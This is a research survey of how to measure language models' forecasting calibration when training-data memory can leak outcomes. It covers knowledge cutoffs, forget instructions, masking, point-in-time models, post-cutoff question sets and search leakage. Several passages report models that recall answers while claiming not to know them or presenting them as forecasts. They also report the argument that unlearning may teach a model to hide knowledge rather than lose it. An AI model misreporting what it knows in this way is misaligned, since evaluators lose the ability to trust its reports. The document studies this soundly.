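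When a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtests, cites earlier work that found different effective cutoffs for different topics and sources within one model. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on news questions last dropped in September 2023, but its accuracy on the financial figures described below fell to about chance after mid-2021. A backtest should therefore measure the cutoff on its own subject. *FinCutBench* (2026) does this for finance. It leaves out the month in which a model's financial knowledge ends and tests the model on up to six months after that. Its data stop in September 2026, which leaves only three months for three of its four main models.

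### Asking the model what it knows

Asking a model for its cutoff gives poor results. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before its stated cutoff. A tester could instead ask the model whether it can answer each question and drop those that get a yes. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method.

FinDendro is a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. It has 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate (raised, lowered or left unchanged). The correct answer is always the figure as first published, even if it was later revised.

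Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For inflation in June 2023, the first prompt asks the model to choose between 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The second asks it to recall the figure and lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so a single choice gives both an answer and a report of whether it is known. The third asks for a prediction and has similar pairs of options. The fourth adds an instruction to the third to assume that today is May 31, 2023.

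A model can often get such questions right without remembering anything, because many figures barely change from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore excluded the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer. For interest rates, "unchanged" was correct in 78% of months, so they averaged the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months. Always answering "unchanged" would then score one third. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

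In the table, "Right" is accuracy on the controlled facts in the first prompt. "Said it knew" is the share of all 2,226 facts for which the model chose a "know" option in the second prompt. "Right when it denied knowing" is accuracy on the facts for which it chose the other option. The last two columns show the effect of adding the date.

| Model | Right | Said it knew | Right when it denied knowing | Said it knew, without → with date | Right, without → with date |
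|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but marked only about 45% of them as known. On the full set, it marked 38% as known. The smaller Qwen models marked about 70% of the facts as known, although their accuracy was not far above chance.

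The gap was widest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but reported knowing only 5% of the prices. When asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it answered that it did not know and guessed $55.51, the exact price. When told the date was December 31, 2020, its "prediction" was also $55.51.

These statements had some value. GPT-5 was right on 95% of the facts it said it knew, and all four of the larger models did better on facts they said they knew than on others from the same period. But a backtest that drops those facts works only if the model has not memorized the rest, and this was not true of GPT-5. Qian and colleagues estimated that its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. It was right on 75% of the facts from before then that it said it did not know, compared with 33% of later facts, which it could not have memorized. Its accuracy on all the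 earlier facts was about 85%, so dropping the ones it said it knew would have removed only a small part of the effect of memory.

GPT-5's denials may have been reasonable in one sense. Picking a familiar figure from four options is easier than recalling it, and someone who is 60% sure of a number might fairly say they don't know it. Low confidence is therefore poor evidence of ignorance in a backtest, because a model with only a partial memory can be unsure of an answer and still lean toward it. Qian and colleagues caution that models might behave differently if asked to give a probability instead of saying whether they know the answer.

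A model's self-reports can also give the wrong end date for its knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B's self-reports indicated knowledge of figures until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. The length of such gaps depends on the threshold the researchers chose. For GPT-4o, a different threshold lengthened it from one quarter to six.

### Telling the model to forget

The date in FinDendro's fourth prompt greatly changed how often most of the larger models reported knowing a fact, but not their answers. The share of facts GPT-5 labeled as known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell by only one point. For facts from before its knowledge cutoff, it labeled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of these were right. A tester unaware that it remembered these facts would have taken it for an excellent forecaster. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead reported knowing more facts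 with the date than without it, but its accuracy did not change either.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested the same kind of instruction on forecasting questions, rather than on questions about published figures like FinDendro's. It used nine models and 477 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models should score equally well on both groups.

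The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. The researchers suggest that models memorize events such as elections better because the press covers them heavily.

Asking the models to reason step by step under the instruction made little difference. The remaining gap was 0.097 for the three models trained specifically to reason and 0.067 for the other six, but three models are too few to show that reasoning training causes larger gaps. A judge model found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' responses and 98.2% of the others', a difference too small to mean much. The gap remained even though nearly all the responses looked clean, so a check of the written reasoning, like the claim-by-claim method described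 earlier, could miss this kind of leakage.

The leakage was sometimes obvious. Despite the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% when asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, citing the parliamentary votes that had ratified a new member.

It is harder to say how much of the 52% comes from memory, because outdated knowledge could also widen the gap. The human baseline described earlier suggests that the later questions were not harder in general. But the human forecasters could read the news in both periods, so their scores do not show how much outdated knowledge lowers a model's score.

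The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with an assumed cutoff of January 2025, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, had 0.204. The researchers attribute the difference to leakage, but DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have had several more months of background information. The sudden rise in each model's error at its own cutoff, described earlier, is better evidence of memory.

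Even a model that used only what was known before 2023, as instructed, would probably show a gap. It would be forecasting the earlier questions from at most about 15 months away and the later ones from at least two years away, so it should do worse on the later ones. The 52% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how far the instruction failed. FinDendro's result doesn't have this problem, because it compares answers about the same facts with and without the date.

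The wording and position of an instruction also matter. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter since 1990 and told it to use nothing from after 2010. When this instruction was only in the system prompt, the model correctly classified growth as above or below 2.5% for 98% of the quarters after 2010, about the same as for earlier ones. When the instruction was also in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13.

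Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the second result is no easier to interpret, even though it looks more like obedience. A wrong or missing answer could mean that the model forecast without using the later data, or that it remembered the answer and imitated someone who didn't know it. They prove that, without further assumptions, no one can tell from the model's outputs which happened. Their proof is similar to Zhang and Stadie's proof about backtest scores.

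Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend the argument to models that developers have trained to forget, because a model may learn to hide what it knows instead of losing it. *TEMPO* (2026) describes one such method, which trains a model to respect a cutoff instead of just telling it to. *TEMPO* includes questions from after February 2026, whose answers neither of its two models could know, to measure how well the models do without memory. If training lowered a model's performance on older questions to that level, that would be some evidence that the training worked, provided the two sets of questions were equally difficult.

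### Hiding names and dates

If instructions cannot keep a model from using its memory, a tester can try to remove whatever triggers it, but a name and a date are often enough to trigger recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic figures by name and date alone. Its monthly US unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points from 1990 to September 2023, and by 0.26 points after its cutoff. The daily closing levels it gave for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, implied the right direction of movement on 81% of days before the cutoff and 46% after it.

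The model could also work out dates from other clues. Given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it named the exact date 47% of the time for days before its cutoff and 8% of the time for days after. Its memory was weaker for less prominent subjects. The share prices it recalled were off by an average of 11% for the largest companies and 25% for the smallest.

The researchers also asked the model for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. For daily levels of the S&P 500 before the cutoff, the correlation between confidence and error size was only −0.14, so the model's confidence only weakly predicted how accurately it had recalled a number.

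To test masking, the researchers replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders in the opening statements of companies' quarterly calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In a wider sample, it identified the company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones. It also correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a masked statement that mentioned order backlogs, a retail division and a change in tax law.

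Dates were harder to recover. The model named the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but for 7% or less of those by each of the other six technology giants tested. A model that identifies the company but not the rough date can still use hindsight, for example by favoring Nvidia in any year, but it cannot recall what happened after the call, such as the share price on a particular day.

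Masking worked better on short texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o identified the company 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with the 1.4% expected from random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

They also tried rewriting the headlines more thoroughly. GPT-4o turned each headline into one sentence about its likely economic effect on the company, without specifics, and then a smaller model masked the sentence. A headline about Amazon launching the Kindle in Mexico became a statement that the firm could gain revenue by reaching new consumers in an unnamed place. GPT-4o then predicted from these sentences whether the share price would rise or fall that day. On days when it made a prediction, it was right 51% to 58% of the time for the seven technology giants.

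The researchers conclude that this method fails too, because the model could still identify some companies. It correctly named Apple from 46% of the sentences about it, but Nvidia from only 0.6%. They also report that it identified a company's industry far more often than chance, but this was true only for consumer companies, at 62%. The rate was about 20% or less for each of the other four groups. Across all the sentences, it was right about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so it may simply have favored "consumer" as an answer.

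After its cutoff, the model identified companies from these sentences nearly as well as before, naming Apple correctly 39% of the time. Its predictions after the cutoff were also no less accurate, although they covered at most 36 days for each company. The experiment therefore does not show that memory improved the predictions, only that a tester cannot be sure the masking worked.

Masking also changes the question, because a sentence vague enough to describe hundreds of companies gives a forecaster little information. Good calibration on such sentences would be weak evidence of good calibration on the questions people actually ask. Keeping enough detail to make a sentence useful often reveals the company.

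### Models trained only on old text

A point-in-time model does not need to forget outcomes, because its training text ends before the events it will forecast. Researchers have trained several families of such models, usually with one version for each year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists TiMaGPT (cutoffs from 2011 to 2022) and ChronoGPT (cutoffs from 1999 to 2024). *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another family, whose developers applied the date limit to the instruction examples as well as the general text.

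A training cutoff guarantees that a model hasn't seen later text only if its training texts are dated correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that could still name the US president in 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which evidently came from the scanned pages.

Most of these models are too small to be useful forecasters. Qian and colleagues tried eleven versions from the three families on FinDendro. Because the models often picked the first multiple-choice option whatever the question, the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each candidate answer. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after every cutoff, close to the 27% expected from guessing. As expected, the models did not know the later facts, but they did not know the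 earlier ones either. Small models memorize less, and a single month's exchange rate may appear only a few times in their training text.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on a trillion tokens of dated web text in chronological order and saved a copy of the model at the end of each year's text, from 2013 to 2024. For the later instruction training, they removed examples that referred to events after the cutoff. The table compares accuracy on standard tests of reasoning and language, with two ordinary Gemma models from Google listed at the bottom.

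| Model | HellaSwag (continuing a text) | ARC-Easy (school science) | Average of available tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| DatedGPT, 2024 version | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Kelly and colleagues' 4B model, 2024 version | 72% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 82% | 69% |

Kelly and colleagues' model comes close to Gemma 3 4B at continuing a text, but it is 27 points behind on school science and 11 points behind on average, about level with a Gemma model a quarter of its size. They still conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. The instruction-trained version met only 31% of the requirements in a test of simple instructions, such as length limits, so it would be hard to get a probability from it. Qian and colleagues did not test these models on FinDendro, but the ordinary Qwen models they did test,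 with 8 and 9 billion parameters, scored only 36% and 37%. A 4-billion-parameter model would probably do little better than chance.

Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, is larger still (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that the training text contains 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other documents. Talkie's developers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their finding that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The developers were still working on tests of its forecasting. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the instruction-trained version of Talkie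 had trouble even filling in missing words.

Benhenda (2026) is more optimistic about model size. *Look-Ahead-Bench* compared ordinary models with Pitinf, a commercial family of point-in-time models, the largest of which it describes as "frontier-level". The ordinary models' trading advantage shrank in the later of two market periods, as expected if memory had helped them in the earlier one. The Pitinf models did not show this pattern, and the larger ones did better. This suggests that size can help, but trading returns do not measure whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

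Testing a point-in-time model, even a strong one, would show only how well that model is calibrated. To learn about a different model, a tester could use the point-in-time model as the control in a difference-in-differences comparison, provided it was not much weaker than the model being tested.

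## Designing questions that postdate training

Post-cutoff questions are questions whose answers did not exist when the model's training ended. A tester who uses them doesn't have to estimate the effect of memory or tell the model to forget anything. But few such questions are available, and some give away their answers in other ways.

### Selecting the questions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the latest training cutoff among the models in the test. If a developer states none, use a measured cutoff or the release date.
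2. Add a buffer of one to a few months, because stated cutoffs are unreliable.
3. Keep only questions that resolved after that date. A stricter version also requires that they opened after it.
4. Remove near-duplicates.
5. Check the base rate, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

Near-duplicates matter because prediction markets often list one event in many versions. Twenty questions about whether a share price will pass different levels may all depend on one piece of news. The bins of a reliability diagram then look well filled, even though one lucky guess about that news counts twenty times.

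The base rate, the share of questions that resolve "yes", affects every score. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built two sets of questions dated to March 2026. The base rate was 22% in the set taken from the prediction market Polymarket and 63% in the set written by language models. A forecaster who gave each set's base rate as the answer to every question would have a Brier score of 0.17 on the first set and 0.23 on the second. A model that gave 20% to every question would have an ECE of 0.02 on the first and 0.43 on the second, so a model that leans toward "no" can appear well calibrated when most questions resolve "no".

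### The shrinking supply of questions

Each new model has a later training cutoff, which disqualifies more existing questions. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (*Introducing FORECAST*, 2025) tested models of different ages on one collection of Metaculus questions. The table shows how many yes-or-no questions in the test set they could use for each model.

| Model | Training cutoff | Usable questions |
|---|---|---|
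| GPT-2 | December 2017 | 401 |
| Pythia | March 2020 | 343 |
| BLOOM | December 2021 | 263 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 226 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | 188 |
| OLMo 2 | December 2023 | 145 |

New events keep supplying new questions, but a tester who wants results when a model comes out can use only events between the model's training cutoff and its release. As that period shrinks, the questions can't look as far ahead. If it lasts two months, no question can run longer than that. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously.

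FABench, the main question set built by Wang and colleagues, shows how short the gap between training cutoffs and test questions has become. Its 287 questions are posed as of July 1, 2026, and all had resolved by September 17. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out in September. A three-month buffer after that cutoff would have excluded every question. Wang and colleagues instead tested the models without a search tool. The best had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for always giving the base rate, so none seems to have memorized many of the outcomes. Weaker traces of the outcomes in training data could still have improved the scores.

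The forecasting company FutureSearch has had to replace its question set twice. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe the second edition in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. It has 1,417 questions, which were asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. They noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after October. They published this in April 2026, so the questions had remained uncontaminated for the newest models for only about four months.

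The third edition has 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 5, has a cutoff of May 2026, so FutureSearch looked for signs that it knew the outcomes:

- Asked about five prominent events in May, such as the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, it got none right.
- Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff.
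- It gave fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most other models.
- In its biggest wins, the main sources it cited all dated from before the forecast date.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the model recalled many outcomes, but they could more easily miss partial memory, which can improve a forecast without making it near-certain. There were also only five recall questions. FutureSearch adds that it cannot rule out a benefit from recency, since a model with better knowledge of the spring's news can search more effectively.

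### Questions that imply their own answers

A model can infer the answer to some questions from the fact that they can already be graded. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Their example is the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 knows that the answer is "no" and might include the question in a backtest. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is in 2025 can work out that nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes" and that the answer must be "no".

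A question about whether something will happen by a distant deadline can resolve "yes" as soon as it happens, but "no" only when the deadline passes. If a tester collects every question that has resolved so far, those with deadlines still in the future will nearly all be "yes". One widely used dataset, from Halawi and colleagues, contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another called PROPHET, had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting.

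If a model with a Brier score of 0.20 uses this reasoning to answer 10% of the questions correctly and with certainty, its score improves to 0.18. A model benefits only if it notices the clue, and Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model did.

One proposed rule removes the problem by allowing a question only if every possible resolution could be checked at the time of the test. For a question with a deadline, this means waiting until the deadline has passed, even if the event has already happened. The tester has to give up some otherwise usable questions, which makes the shortage worse.

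FABench seems to break this rule. Its questions have deadlines up to 184 days after July 1, 2026, yet all of them had resolved by mid-September. Any with later deadlines must have resolved early, usually because the event had happened. The prompt set the forecast date as July 1, but the software that ran the GPT models also gave them the actual date. Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions this affects.

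### Questions written after the event

Testers who run short of questions can have a language model write new ones from news articles. This supplies thousands of questions on many subjects, but the articles already report what happened. Paleka and colleagues examined Daily Oracle, a benchmark made this way. One of its questions asks whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so a forecaster who recognizes the style can guess that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues give a subjective estimate that over 90% of the benchmark's questions are too specific in this way.

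News reports also favor things that happened. Journalists may report that schools in Nevada have closed, but they rarely report that schools in Washington have stayed open. Companies that fail also drop out of the news. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have asked about a company's revenue in late 2025. If the company shut down early in 2025, a question writer working from later articles is unlikely to think of that question.

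To measure how much such patterns reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in a set and tested it on the later ones. The model had no access to news or to the outcomes of the later questions. In their main text, they report an accuracy of over 80% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In their appendix, they report up to 80% on its four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The model did much worse on questions that people had written in advance, scoring 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

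These figures show how much a model could gain from the wording if it had already learned from the question set. A model new to the questions would probably gain less. Even a modest gain would make a calibration test misleading, though, because the model's confidence would partly reflect how questions are written rather than how events unfold.

Some benchmarks of this kind add altered questions with the opposite answer, which balances "yes" and "no" but leaves the odd level of detail. The wording can also contain the answer. Wang and colleagues note that over 40% of the questions selected for another set, OpenForesight, had this problem before its developers edited them. They also describe a subtler bias in Hindcast, which keeps only those real Polymarket questions for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that won. This excludes questions on which the public evidence pointed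 the wrong way, so a confident model will look better calibrated than it is.

For FABench, Wang and colleagues tried to choose questions without using the outcomes. Many questions concern scheduled releases, such as company earnings and official statistics, and a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published by the forecast date. For example, one question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter. Other questions come from event calendars and from markets that were open on the forecast date. The first release did not follow this method throughout, because the models that wrote the first round of questions, on subjects such as sports and weather, could search the open web, where some outcomes were visible.

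### Leakage through search

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, the tester usually sets the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these date filters with 393 resolved Metaculus questions. A language model judged whether each of about 39,000 pages from Google contained information from after the forecast date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one stated the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

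They describe four ways in which this happens:

- The site has updated an old page. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article has new material around it. Beside a 2016 article on North Korean missiles, a list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- The page gives the wrong date. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
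- The page omits something. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page stated the answer. Gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 both with no pages and with only clean ones. Its score fell to 0.11 when it read pages with strong leaks. The average effect over a whole backtest would be smaller, because these questions were chosen for having a leak available.

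The share of pages with later information was lower for recent questions, at 27% for 2025 compared with 46% for 2021. But searches can still reveal the answers to post-cutoff questions, which are always recent. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected search results for prediction-market questions in September 2026 while the questions were still open. After 60 of them had resolved, they ran the same searches again with date filters. The new results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. With results from the worst service, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.22 using results collected in advance. The model had come out before the questions opened, so memory cannot explain the difference.

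Date filters also rely on dates that are often missing. Only 37% of the documents in that study had a date, and 7% of those dates were later than the day Tao and colleagues retrieved the document. Many of these documents were previews of sports events that carried the date of the event, and the site later replaced their text with the result.

Even correctly dated, unaltered pages can leak information if the search engine ranks them using later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal" limited to early 2022 returned, among its top five results, a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer. Paleka and colleagues can only infer that later knowledge affected the rankings.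 If they are right, checking each page for later information would not help, because the leak comes from the engine's choice of pages.

Some testers add more safeguards to an ordinary search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: a date filter, a language model that rejects results with later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. But rejecting pages can introduce a bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page now reporting the outcome may originally have argued that the opposite would happen. A forecaster at the time would have read that argument and might have been misled, so removing the page makes the question easier.

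### Frozen document collections

A safer approach is to save the documents before the outcome exists and let the model search only those. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) did this for the first edition of FutureSearch's benchmark, with tens of thousands of web pages for each question. Because the collection does not change, researchers can also test later models on the same evidence. *FutureSim* instead replays January to March 2026 by giving models dated news articles in order.

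Even when pages are saved, their ranking can still depend on today's search engine. FutureSearch's system, for example, runs each query through a live search engine, drops any page that is not in the saved collection, and writes new summaries of the rest. FABench avoids relying on today's engine by ranking its archive of about 20 million news pages with a keyword method that uses only the archived text. *ForecastGym* does so by saving the search results themselves every two days while each question is open.

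*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that a frozen collection cuts the model off from the live web. Agentic Time Machine lets the model search the web and then filters the results. Wang and colleagues criticize the filter because it has access to the correct answer. In one case, it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was right.

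FABench combines its archive with a filtered web search, but the filter uses neither the question nor the answer. Wang and colleagues tested eight models with each source separately. All eight had better Brier scores with the web search than with the archive, but the difference was at most 0.012. Since the archive contains only pages saved before the forecast date, this small difference suggests that any leakage through the filter probably had little effect.

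The choice of documents affects calibration as well as accuracy. Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 under two conditions, one in which it did its own research in their frozen document collection and one in which it received summaries prepared by another system. The calibration part of its Brier score was 0.005 with its own research and 0.015 with the summaries. Tao and colleagues found that changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models they compared on the same documents were only 0.027 apart. A calibration result from such a test therefore reflects both the model and its sources.

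### KalshiBench

Withholding the search tool avoids these problems and tests only what the model learned in training. Nel did this in KalshiBench, a test of calibration on post-cutoff questions. The questions come from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract has written rules for deciding the outcome.

Nel started with 1,531 questions that had resolved between September 2021 and November 2025, with no more than two from any series of similar contracts. The latest cutoff among the five models was October 2025, so Nel kept questions that resolved after October 1 and drew 300 at random. They covered 46 days and 13 categories, and sports was the largest category at 28%. The base rate was 40%.

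The test left no buffer between the models' training cutoffs and the outcomes they had to predict. Two of the five models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, have a stated cutoff of October 2025, and if that means the end of the month, their training data could include some of the outcomes. There is little sign that any overlap helped, since all five models were right on 64% to 69% of the questions and always answering "no" would have been right on 60%.

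The prompt asked each model to reason, answer "yes" or "no", and give its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes". Nel reported an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.284 and 0.298 for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, and 0.395 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning, and Nel concluded that more reasoning can make calibration worse.

### What GPT-5.2's confidence figures meant

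GPT-5.2's reported accuracy was strangely low, at 34%, on the 104 questions where it gave its highest confidence, which averaged 96%. A model that was wrong this often on yes-or-no questions could have reached 66% by reversing its answers. The full reliability data suggest another explanation for the low figure.

| Average confidence | Questions | Reported accuracy | Questions × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
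| 3% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 57% | 42 | 42.9% | 18 |
| 66% | 50 | 48.0% | 24 |
| 75% | 41 | 48.8% | 20 |
| 84% | 62 | 38.7% | 24 |
| 96% | 104 | 33.7% | 35 |
| Total | 300 | | 121 |

The last column adds up to 121, the number of questions that resolved "yes". GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions (65%) correctly, according to figures elsewhere in the paper. The third column therefore shows how often the event happened, not the model's accuracy. That is the right comparison if the confidence figures are probabilities of "yes", as the prompt requested.

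GPT-5.2 was much more likely to be reporting confidence in its own answer than the probability of "yes". It gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions but answered "yes" on only 69. If the figures were probabilities of "yes", then on at least 230 questions it answered "no" while rating "yes" as more likely. The prompt also encourages the model to report confidence in its own answer, because the last line tells it that if it is 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time.

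Suppose the model answers "no" with 95% confidence, and the event does not happen. If the 95% refers to the model's own answer, the squared error is 0.0025. Nel's scoring treats it as a 95% probability of "yes", which gives a squared error of 0.90.

Another table in the paper supports this explanation. In it, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, so it was right on about 72% of them, not 34%.

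If GPT-5.2's figures are read as confidence in its own answers, they average 80%, about 15 points above its accuracy. Nel's error rates for different confidence levels suggest that the model was overconfident throughout the range, so its ECE would also be about 0.15. By the same rough calculation, its Brier score would be about 0.25, close to the 0.24 for always giving the base rate. Nel reported 0.433, which is far worse than that baseline.

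The other models' figures show the same mismatch to different degrees. The average confidence in the table below counts 20% as 80% confidence in the opposite answer, so it is about the same whichever way a model understood the prompt.

| Model | Reported ECE | Figures above 50% | "Yes" answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 123 | 109 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 points |
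| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 257 | 96 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 222 | 81 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 299 | 69 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 180 | 72 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its reported ECE is probably about right. The other three seem to have mixed the two meanings, so their reported ECEs are hard to interpret. All five models are still overconfident, and Claude is still the least overconfident. But GPT-5.2 is no longer clearly the worst, which removes most of the evidence that its extended reasoning harmed calibration.

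This explanation is an inference from the tables in the December 2025 version of the paper, and only the individual responses could confirm it. A tester can catch the problem before scoring by counting how often a model's answer contradicts its probability. Asking for a single number also helps. Under FABench's prompt, the model gives only the probability that the stated condition will be met, with no separate "yes" or "no" that its confidence could refer to.

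## Benchmarks of unresolved future events

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the events resolve and scores them afterwards. A model cannot have memorized an outcome that has not happened yet, so w in the formula for partial memory is zero, whatever the model's real training cutoff. Live tests also need no date filters or frozen document collections, because a model may use anything it finds on the web on the day of its forecast.

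The main drawback of these benchmarks is the wait for results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes forecasts up to ten years ahead. In July 2024, the institute gave 90 questions from forecasting sites to a group of superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that only 57 had resolved by August 2026.

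Developers replace models faster than the questions resolve. GPT-5 first took part on August 31, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before GPT-5's one-year forecasts resolved, and the ten-year forecasts will not resolve until 2035.

A live test is also hard to repeat. ForecastBench does not accept forecasts on questions that have already resolved, so a team that improves its system cannot test the new version on them. To compare the new version with the old one, the team has to enter both in a later round and wait for its questions to resolve.

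### A round of ForecastBench

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design. The institute has since revised it, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explained in October 2025. Every two weeks, an automated system now draws 500 yes-or-no questions of two kinds:

- The 250 market questions come from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and the forecasting sites Metaculus and RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.
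- For the 250 dataset questions, software fills in templates with figures from public sources on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and facts listed on Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later.

The system fixes the questions ten days before the forecast date, which leaves time for any human survey. AI teams receive them 24 hours before the forecast date, too late to answer them all by hand. On the main leaderboard, each question comes with a "freeze value", the market price or latest data from around the day the system drew the questions. Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, covering dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

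Every night, the system checks which questions have resolved. Entrants in different months answer different questions, so it then adjusts their scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the forecast date:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

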